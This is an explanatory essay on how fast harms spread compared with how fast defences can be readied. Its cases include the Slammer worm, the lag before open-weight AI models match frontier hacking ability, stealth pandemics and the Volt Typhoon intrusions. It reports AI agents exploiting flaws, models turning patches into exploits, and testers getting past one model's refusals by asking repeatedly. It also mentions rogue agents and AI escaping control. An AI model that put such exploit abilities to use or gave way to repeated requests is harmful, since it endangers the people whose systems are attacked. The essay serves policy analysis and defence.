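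Slammer was fast because it was small enough to fit into one packet of data, which an infected machine could send to random internet addresses without waiting for a reply. Each machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for its targets to answer, and its infections doubled about every 37 minutes.

Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick given that they first had to notice the problem and work out what it was. The number of machines infected with Code Red would have about tripled in an hour (2^(60/37) ≈ 3.1), but Slammer had already infected nearly every machine it could by then. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking reduced the congestion but did not limit the spread.

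The worm carried no code meant to do damage, but its traffic was enough to cancel flights and disable cash machines. Moore and colleagues estimate that if it had stopped sending after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and many infected machines might have stayed undetected for later use.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the previous July, six months before the worm appeared, but CU Times' *Fifteen Minutes of Infamy* (2003) reported that many sites had not installed it. No human could have reacted in time on the day, but a good deal of routine maintenance beforehand would have made a fast reaction unnecessary.

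### Exploits and patches

Attackers often exploit software flaws before organisations have installed the patches. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were known to use. If organisations fixed the same share of the remaining flaws each day, about 94% would still be open after five days. The comparison is rough because the two companies studied different sets of flaws.

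AI can reduce the time attackers need. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 against 15 known software flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw, but only 7% without the descriptions. Publishing a flaw so that defenders can fix it may therefore also give an AI agent most of what it needs to exploit it. The experiment was small, and GPT-4 was much weaker than later systems, such as the rogue agents of 2026.

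Defenders can use the same abilities. In the final of a 2025 competition run by the US research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Such systems make writing patches much faster, but installing patches still takes time. An organisation has to find every machine that runs the faulty software, check that the patch won't break anything, and restart the machines when nobody depends on them, so a hospital can't patch a patient monitor during an operation.

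Until that changes, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the first days after a flaw becomes public, because an attacker needs only one working exploit and one unpatched machine, while defenders have to patch every machine.

### Responses that keep pace

Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm* (2003) agreed and called for an automated shutdown procedure on a large share of networks. Such a system would cut off a machine or a section of a network as soon as its traffic looked suspicious, and people would investigate afterwards. It would have to act almost at once, because at Slammer's initial rate one infected machine would become about 130 after one minute and nearly 18,000 after two.

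Stock exchanges already use automatic stops, called circuit breakers. In the United States, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Much shorter pauses can also work. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, heavy automated selling drove down the price of S&P 500 futures within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then stopped trading in them for five seconds. American regulators later found that selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the pause, and the price soon began to recover.

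A pause in market trading gives people time to notice that prices have become absurd and start buying. A computer worm can still spread once a pause ends, so isolating infected machines helps only if defenders use the time to remove the worm or patch the other machines.

Measures that lengthen the doubling time apply to everyone all the time, so they work without anyone raising an alarm. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at the computer company Hewlett-Packard, proposed limiting each computer to about one connection to a new address per second. Ordinary users would rarely notice, because their machines mostly contact the same few addresses. But a machine infected with Slammer would have slowed from 4,000 attempts a second to one. If every machine had been limited this way, the worm's doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to more than nine hours, and the operators who took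 an hour to react would have had plenty of time.

But if only half the machines have the limit, the other half keep spreading the worm at full speed, and the doubling time rises only to about 17 seconds. The measure is cheap, but it is effective only if nearly everyone adopts it.

The equivalent in an epidemic is anything that reduces contact or makes it safer, from staying at home to cleaning indoor air. Testing people and tracing their contacts also slows the spread, if tracers find the contacts before they infect others. Esvelt expects even the best tracing to fail against influenza, which often passes to the next person about two and a half days after infection. He suggests a phone app that would warn people when the disease reached a friend of a friend of a friend, so they could take precautions before any direct contact fell ill.

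### False alarms and fast mistakes

An automatic defence will often be wrong, because it has to act before there is time to gather strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital suffers one serious attack every ten years, and that an automatic system would prevent it by disconnecting the network in time. The system also disconnects the network by mistake once every 1,000 hours, or about 88 times in ten years. If staff need an hour to restore the connection each time, the false alarms keep the network offline for 88 hours in total, much less than the nine days (216 hours) that the Mississippi hospital spent working on paper. If they need three hours, the total is about 263 hours, and the hospital would be better off without the system.

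The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system shuts off. Moore and colleagues point out that Slammer was an easy case because operators could recognise its traffic and few important services needed the channel it used. If it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

Automatic defences can also make a crisis worse. During the flash crash, many trading firms' systems stopped trading because prices were moving strangely. Each firm was protecting itself sensibly, but together they removed most of the buyers, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. When China introduced circuit breakers for its stock market in January 2016, they ended trading early on two of the first four days. Investors seem to have hurried to sell before the next halt, and the regulators suspended the scheme within the week.

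Automatic updates can spread a defensive mistake faster than people can fix it. The security company CrowdStrike frequently updates its software this way so that the software can recognise new attacks. In July 2024 one faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time.

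These failures are a reason to choose automatic actions that people can quickly reverse. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Disconnecting a laptop for ten minutes is also easy to undo, so a system can do it on slight suspicion. Shutting down a power station can endanger people, so it makes sense to demand better evidence first, even if the shutdown sometimes comes too late as a result.

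### What slows a harm down

Few harms keep spreading at their initial speed. The Slammer worm used so much of the internet's capacity that it slowed its own growth after about three minutes. Biology can impose stricter limits. Esvelt helped invent the gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild species as the animals breed. He regards it as one of the less dangerous self-spreading technologies because it takes many generations to spread, is easy to detect, and gives scientists time to release a second gene drive that overwrites the first.

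People also slow the spread of a harm when they are afraid of it. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to study visits to American businesses in the spring of 2020, comparing places that had ordered people to stay at home with neighbouring places that had not. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but the legal orders explained only seven of those points, because most people had changed their behaviour without being told to. A forecast that assumes an outbreak will keep growing exponentially at its early rate will therefore usually be too high, especially if the disease kills many of the people it infects.

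This is a good reply to the most extreme forecasts, but some slow responses would still fail. Fear can't slow a disease that spreads for years before anyone falls ill, and an attacker who starts an outbreak in 32 places at once skips the first five doublings. Some people also have to keep working, even when afraid, to supply others with food, water and power. They would need protective equipment or cleaner air to do so safely.

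Physical limits also slow the response. Vaccines take time to manufacture and deliver. Software faces fewer such limits, which is why the Slammer worm could spread around the world in ten minutes, infecting machines whose owners had not yet installed the available patch.

Slow harms are not always manageable either. HIV spreads far more slowly than Omicron, but after decades of work scientists still have no vaccine. Esvelt puts HIV's death toll at 36 million.

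## Dangerous AI capabilities that spread before defences are ready

When a company trains an AI model that can break into hospital networks or help make a virus, it can at first decide who uses the model and block dangerous requests. Later, perhaps within a year, somebody else publishes a model with the same ability, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. If defenders are ready by then, they can prevent the harm instead of having to catch up with attacks that have already begun.

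### Why restrictions weaken over time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier (the most capable models at any given time) and controlling a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Training a frontier model costs more every year, so only a few organisations can do it and governments can keep track of them. But once one model has reached a given level of capability, reproducing that level gets cheaper, and terrorists need only a model that is good enough for their attack.

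Toner imagines a history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors watch large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI is developing this way, though nuclear technology did not. She writes that work that once needed a world-class computing centre can often be done a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. *Open-weight models*, a running survey by the research organisation Epoch AI of models that anyone can download, gives an even shorter delay. In August 2025 it said that models on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance in a year or less.

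Toner accepts that a single AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. She proposes preparing during the adaptation buffer, before a foreseen capability becomes widely available. For example, governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security, or could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Security companies could build the abilities of the newest models into ordinary defensive software. She offers these as a sketch and says specialists would have to choose the actual measures.

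Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay wide availability, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for months or years. They can also anticipate a capability earlier by forecasting it and by running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. When she wrote, Toner believed that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

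### Is the buffer long enough?

A defence is ready in time if

W + L ≥ S + D

Here W is the warning people get before a frontier model has the capability, and L is the lag before an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, matches it. The buffer is W plus L. S is the time before anyone starts work on the defence, and D is the time needed to build and deploy it. Suppose L is six months, there was no warning (so W is zero), and officials take two months to act. That leaves four months for D. With a year's warning, they would have 16 months.

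Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were three months behind the frontier on average, using an index that combines many general tests. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at four months.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute separately estimated how far open-weight models lag closed ones at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its staff gave models 70 tasks, such as exploiting a website or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. For each open-weight model, they looked for a closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5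 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The same tests support Toner's point about price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released about five months later, cost $0.28.

Other estimates for hacking are similar. According to The Decoder, the company Lyptus Research found that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months. It also found that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a human would need, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures hold, closed models will complete tasks twice as long by the time open models reach today's frontier, and defenders will have a new level of capability to prepare for. The newest estimate, which Epoch AI published in October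 2026, is a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The lag in hacking may therefore have stopped shrinking, although the two organisations used different tests.

The most capable attackers probably won't have to wait as long as these figures suggest, since they may steal a closed model or get round its safeguards. The figures also don't cover biology, and UK AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities.

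Many defences take longer than seven months.

| Defence | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Organisations fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to use | about 55 days |
| The US regulator reviews a new drug once trials are over | 6 to 10 months (official targets) |
| Scientists develop a COVID-19 vaccine and a regulator authorises it | 326 days from the genome |
| A power company replaces a burnt-out transformer | up to several years |
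| An infrastructure operator patches old software | sometimes years or decades |

The last two rows come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a plan for AI and national security by a safety researcher and two technology executives. It explains that some systems cannot stop running for an update and some software comes from companies that no longer exist. Its figures are extremes, but old systems are common. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office listed the ten federal computer systems most in need of modernisation, which were between 8 and 51 years old.

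Even when a stockpile can be bought quickly, a government may take years to build it. The United States handed out most of the N95 masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

In the inequality, a defence is either ready or not, but many defences are partly ready. If organisations keep fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, about 21% are still open after four months and 7% after seven. Three more months of buffer would therefore give them time to fix about two-thirds of the flaws left at four months, though an attacker who needs only one flaw might still find it.

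Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Infrastructure may prove too hard to overhaul, or a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no lag. Something close to this happened in 2026. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By the company's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, just above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's much more restricted Mythos 5. Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that this one test overstates the model's overall ability. But the base model was already public, so anyone with enough computing power and skill could have tried to improve it in the same way.

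Several threats may also arrive together. If two defences each need four months of work from the same engineers, finishing both takes eight months, so a six-month buffer is long enough for either one but not for both. Toner imagines new kinds of misuse, economic disruption, international conflict and AI systems that might escape control all arriving within a few years, and writes that in that world "I don't particularly like our chances".

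### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) lists Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks among the early users. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began.

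Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The work had already sped up before Mythos Preview. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox. The 14 most serious were equal in number to almost a fifth of the serious flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025, according to Anthropic. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both better models and better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports.

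Software makers had long thought it unrealistic to eliminate every way of attacking a browser, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for anyone without a huge budget. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now have "a chance to win, decisively". The number of flaws Mozilla has repaired is impressive, but it doesn't show how many remain or how many of the repaired ones an attacker would have found.

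Security patches also help attackers, who can study them to find the flaws they fix. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, working alone from 18 Firefox patches, wrote eight programs that could run an attacker's code. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also do some of this when the company switched off their safeguards.

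How soon others caught up depends on the task and on what counts as available. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to paying customers within weeks, though with safeguards of its own. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came closer to catching up in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, used the same simulated company network as before, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one attempt out of ten and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It was much further behind at writing exploits. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, which the best models managed in 20 tasks on average.

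UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once someone had given it access to their networks. However, the simulated network used in the testing had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

By October, an open-weight model could also write browser exploits. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox patches into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The patches were public, but Mozilla had not yet shipped them to users. At least some of the capability that made Mythos Preview alarming in April was therefore available to anyone within seven months.

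Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights and gave vetted security partners two weeks with the model first, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Two weeks is enough for a partner to repair its most important products, but at the 55-day rate, organisations would have fixed only about 16% of their known flaws by then.

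Project Glasswing succeeded where it applied, but that was an unusually easy case. Mozilla controls its own code and can send an update to hundreds of millions of people. A small hospital that depends on a program that nobody maintains cannot repair it, even if an AI model finds every flaw. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think defenders like Mozilla may have needed only a few weeks, whereas vaccines, stockpiles and tougher infrastructure take far longer.

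### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues would concentrate on stopping terrorists and other rogue actors from getting dangerous AI. They argue that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a new pathogen spreads while scientists are still working on a treatment, and in infrastructure, because an intruder needs only one overlooked flaw. They make an exception for frequently updated software such as Chrome, which fits Mozilla's experience. They would let a technology spread if defenders have the advantage, and restrict it if attackers have the advantage and could cause a catastrophe.

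The restrictions would apply to chips, weights and the use of finished models. Governments would license exports of advanced AI chips and inspect the sites where the chips are supposed to be. The chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and switch off in a forbidden country. AI companies would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, although Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that they could keep out the most capable states. By international agreement, nobody would publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who have a legitimate need for more access.

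The strongest reason for this last rule is that nobody can recall published weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that the company permanently loses these options once others have copies. The company can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can often undo that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks in the hacking tests, but the testers usually got past this by asking again a few times.

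In June 2026, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the public release of OpenAI's newest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. It could do this because the companies still controlled the models. No government could have suspended GLM-5.2 in the same way. Delaying a release therefore has option value, because the developer can still publish the model later.

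Delaying the release of open-weight models also has drawbacks. These models let a hospital analyse its records without sending them to another company, and they allow safety research that requires access to the weights. A ban that applied to everyone would also prevent defenders from using a model to find flaws.

### Can restrictions hold?

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", replied to calls for such restrictions. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls have worked reasonably well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since its core techniques are widely known. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls, and a society that had relied on them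 would then have few other defences.

They also expect the controls to grow. A government serious about stopping a capability from spreading would have to license models and ban some open releases, and might end up restricting researchers' travel. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of encryption software as if it were a weapon, then largely dropped the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so this episode is a poor guide to technologies that favour attackers.

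Kapoor and Narayanan's example of automatic bug-finding tools is more relevant. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Attackers can use them, but defenders have benefited more, partly because they have better access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rougher, and that teenagers could take down major websites before defences improved. Society could tolerate those attacks while it learned to prevent them because the websites came back online.

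Hendrycks and colleagues propose many layers of protection and do not claim that any is perfect, so it is not quite fair to say that they rely on a single chokepoint. But some of these layers block different routes by which a capability could spread. Controls on chips do not stop a company from publishing its weights, and good security at an American company does not stop a Chinese one from training a similar model. Suppose that a capability could spread by theft, open release or cheaper training, and that the controls have an independent 80% chance (an invented figure) of blocking each route for a year. The chance that all three routes stay blocked is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

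Advocates of nonproliferation and advocates of resilience disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and want policymakers to use the time it gains to make society more resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. When Toner presses other advocates of nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of a year or two. She supports some of the same measures for a different purpose. Export controls might limit who can build a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, though they cannot stop someone from running eight in a basement.

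The disagreement is mainly about dangers for which a short delay is not enough, especially biological ones. If open-weight models can match frontier models within months but a new medicine takes years, Toner's approach works only with very early warning, and the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues works only if controls hold for years. The evidence on hacking gives little reason to expect controls to hold that long. The case is stronger for starting early on measures that need no new invention. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

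Governments have been slow to start even on these. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government has a poor record on these, whereas the president can restrict an AI company almost alone. In June 2026 leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations. If open models are six months behind and there has been no earlier warning, a government that spends a year arguing about a defence will start work on it six months after open models gain the capability.

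## Threats noticed only when it is too late to stop them

Most emergency responses begin when somebody sees damage. This works if the damage follows soon after its cause, as it did at the Mississippi hospital. If the damage takes years to appear, its cause has had years to spread, and a response that would have worked at the start may no longer be enough.

### The stealth pandemic

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of pandemic that could make societies collapse. A "Wildfire" pandemic kills so many people, so visibly, that the workers who supply food, water and power die or stay at home. In a "Stealth" pandemic, the virus causes mild symptoms or none at first, and kills or disables people only years later, after most people have caught it.

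HIV is the model for the second kind. Its early symptoms are often too mild to notice, and without treatment it typically leads to AIDS and death after eight to ten years. HIV spreads slowly, but Gopal and colleagues imagine a virus with a similar delay that spreads about as easily as COVID-19. They think it would almost certainly go undetected today, because laboratories rarely sequence samples from people who seem to have a cold.

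No known pathogen behaves this way. Tuberculosis can stay dormant, and the chickenpox virus can return as shingles decades after infection, but neither infects most people within a decade and then kills or disables a large share of them. Gopal and colleagues therefore consider a natural stealth pandemic very unlikely and worry mainly about a deliberate one. Each of the dangerous traits exists somewhere in nature. That is a reason to prepare, but it does not show that anyone could combine them.

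### How many cases stay hidden

Suppose the number of people infected doubles every T days, and each of them falls ill L days after infection. Everyone who is ill today caught the virus at least L days ago. Since then the total has doubled L/T times, so for each person who is ill, the number of people infected is

2^(L/T)

If an infection stays silent for 100 days and the number of people infected doubles every ten days, that number grows by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024 during the silent period. About 1,000 people are infected for each one who is ill, so a hospital that isolated every patient would miss almost everyone infected.

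| Silent period (L) | Doubling time (T) | People infected for each person ill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3 days | about 3 |
| 100 days | 20 days | 32 |
| 100 days | 10 days | about 1,000 |
| 9 years | 1 year | about 500 |

The last row combines an HIV-like delay with an invented doubling time. It shows that a slow infection can be as well hidden as a fast one, because the ratio depends only on how many times the number of infections doubles before people fall ill.

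Doctors are also unlikely to recognise a new disease from a single patient. If they need to see 50 similar cases first, about 51,000 people are infected by the time they raise the alarm. The silent period thus adds to the usual delay in detecting any epidemic.

This formula, like the one for delays, holds only until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. With infections doubling every ten days, that would take less than a year, so if the silent period lasted three years, most people could be infected long before the first patient fell ill.

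### Sequencing without a named target

An ordinary laboratory test for a virus looks for a known genetic sequence, so it can't find a virus that nobody knows about. Untargeted (metagenomic) sequencing reads fragments of whatever DNA and RNA a sample contains. Gopal and colleagues propose using it regularly on city wastewater and on sewage from aircraft and major travel hubs. Computers would compare results from many places over time and flag any sequence that was becoming more common at a roughly exponential rate.

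An attacker who knew which sequences a monitoring system was looking for might be able to avoid them. Evading a system that looks for growth is much harder, because a virus has to multiply to cause a pandemic.

A virus is hard to find in sewage because most of the genetic material there comes from other sources. Simon Grimm and colleagues, in a study of existing sewage data first circulated in 2023, estimated what share of the genetic material would come from the COVID-19 virus if 1% of the local population caught it in a week. The estimates ranged from about four fragments in ten billion to about two in ten million, depending on which data they used. To find 100 fragments of the virus, a laboratory would have to read roughly 400 million fragments in the best case and 260 billion in the worst. Reading more fragments costs more, so the same warning could cost hundreds of times more with one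 set of methods than with another. Laboratories can reduce the cost by concentrating the viruses they expect to find, but they might then miss an unfamiliar one.

More sensitive monitoring gives more time to respond, but the gain can be small. If a system detects a virus when 0.1% of the population is infected, the virus could reach everyone after about ten more doublings, or about 100 days if infections double every ten days. A system ten times as sensitive would detect it at 0.01%, about 33 days earlier. If infections doubled every three days, the gain would be only about ten days.

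How early a warning needs to come depends on its purpose. If monitoring detected the virus with a three-year silent period only after almost nine months, when 1% of the world was infected, health authorities would have about two months to stop it from reaching most people. That is probably too little time, but scientists would have more than two years to look for a treatment before the first patients fell ill. Antiretroviral drugs can hold off AIDS indefinitely in people who already have HIV, so even a late warning might save a great many lives.

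Testing nasal swabs from travellers is an alternative to testing sewage. A swab from an infected person contains far less unrelated material than sewage does, but provides information about only that person. If one traveller in 1,000 is infected, 1,000 random swabs have a 63% chance of including at least one from an infected person, and 3,000 swabs have a 95% chance.

Neither method can identify a dangerous virus from its growth alone. Winter colds and new COVID-19 variants grow too, so the system would flag them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags 200 sequences a year and that a real stealth pandemic begins once in 50 years. There would be 10,000 flags for each real threat. If experts could immediately dismiss 99% of them, about two a year would remain. Scientists could investigate that many, but the public would soon lose patience with a government that closed schools for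 each one.

### Acting before anyone is ill

Gopal and colleagues want governments to recruit, in advance, scientists and doctors who can assess a suspicious virus within days. In the easiest case, the virus's genome would show clearly that somebody had engineered it to cause harm, and the experts could quickly agree on a warning. If the virus looked natural, they could say only that it was unusual and caused few symptoms. Gopal and colleagues expect that the easy case is by far the most likely, but this is a guess, because nobody has yet encountered such attackers.

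After a preliminary warning, health workers would use ordinary targeted tests to find infected people, probably starting with flight crews and frequent travellers. Doctors would then check them for early signs of the predicted damage. Waiting until the doctors agree makes the final warning more credible, but if infections double every ten days, there will be eight times as many after a month.

Even a correct warning might not persuade politicians. They would have to order expensive and unpopular measures while hospitals were still empty, to prevent deaths that might occur after they had left office. Gopal and colleagues consider elected representatives among the least likely to act. They suggest briefing the armed forces in advance, because the public would notice if soldiers and their families began taking extreme precautions. They still expect many people to dismiss the threat as a conspiracy,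 as some did during COVID-19 even when the deaths were visible.

### Hidden access to infrastructure

An intruder in a computer network can also go undetected for years. In February 2024, agencies from the United States and four allies warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they say works for the Chinese state. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the group had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers' main aim was to prepare to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, rather than to spy.

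Volt Typhoon often gets in through a flaw in a router or firewall, then looks for an administrator's password and logs in with it. The hackers mostly use tools already on the machines, a technique known as living off the land, so there is little malicious software for a scanner to find. Once inside, they do very little. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours, when a login would have looked odd. At one organisation they had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

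These habits also make it hard to confirm that the hackers have gone. CISA found that they repeatedly copied the database that holds every user's password in scrambled form, probably from three servers at one organisation over four years. Repairing the original flaw therefore doesn't lock them out. The organisation has to replace every password they might have, and if it overlooks one way in, they can return and copy the new ones. The hackers also delete selected logs, which investigators would need to work out where they have been.

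Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance the hackers still have access after a clean-up, and that a search would find them 70% of the time if they do. If the search finds nothing, the chance that they still have access falls to 0.06/0.86, or about 7%. If missing logs mean the search would find them only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 0.14/0.94, or about 15%.

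American officials have claimed success against the campaign. "The good news is, they really failed," said Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency, quoted in TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. She said the government and private companies had found the hackers, worked out their methods and taught others to look for them. The hackers had spent ten months in 2023 in the network of one known victim, a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts.

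Later findings make her claim look premature. The security company Dragos reported that a group it closely links to Volt Typhoon was still embedding itself in American utilities in 2025. Dragos's chief executive, quoted on SoylentNews, said the intruders had entered the systems that control industrial processes and that what they learned there was useful only for causing disruption.

In October 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen described a network of hijacked routers and other devices that Volt Typhoon used to hide where its attacks came from. The group had begun building it before American authorities dismantled an older one in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). It used some of the devices for a single session and then restored them to their original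 state. In The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), Lumen's lead researcher cautions that his team's observations are not a complete record of the group's activity. Walter may well be right about the intruders that officials found and removed, but nobody can count the ones they missed.

CISA recommends storing logs in a central system, and Lumen's researchers recommend keeping them longer. Both measures make a search more likely to find evidence of a break-in, but only if they are in place before it happens, because an organisation can't recover records it never kept.

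### Small harms that add up

Some of the harms people fear from AI might build up from many changes that each seem tolerable. Such harms would be harder to watch for than a definite threat like a virus or a hacker.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until an event that society could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

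A country's spare capacity to handle emergencies could shrink unnoticed. Suppose it starts with 100 units, which might be money, trained staff or public trust. AI-related harms use up five units a year and repairs restore three, so 40 units remain after 30 years. The country could manage an emergency that requires 40 units at any time until then, but not in the 31st year. The yearly harm would have stayed the same, and the country would have seemed to cope with it each time.

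Kasirzadeh illustrates her argument with an imagined world in 2040, in which many people have lost their jobs to AI, surveillance is everywhere and few people trust what they read. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

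She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This supports her claim that a collapse could spread quickly, but not her claim that it would be permanent. The same connections let scientists share the virus's genome and countries trade vaccines, and most societies resumed normal life within a few years.

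In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) examines more closely how one harm could worsen another. He argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world at first, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions, so his argument doesn't depend on a sudden loss of control.

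Threats interact mainly through harms that reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up staff and money, as COVID-19 did in Britain's health system, and leave people too tired to respond to the next one. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to solve a problem may notice it least. If disinformation also spreads, people may not agree on what has gone wrong.

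Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI might help. He acknowledges that harms can also offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. But many of the harms in his model are less dramatic and might not prompt anyone to act.

### When institutions can no longer correct the problem

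Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters, courts and governments might be unable to correct the change even if it takes decades, because their power to do so also depends on people being needed.

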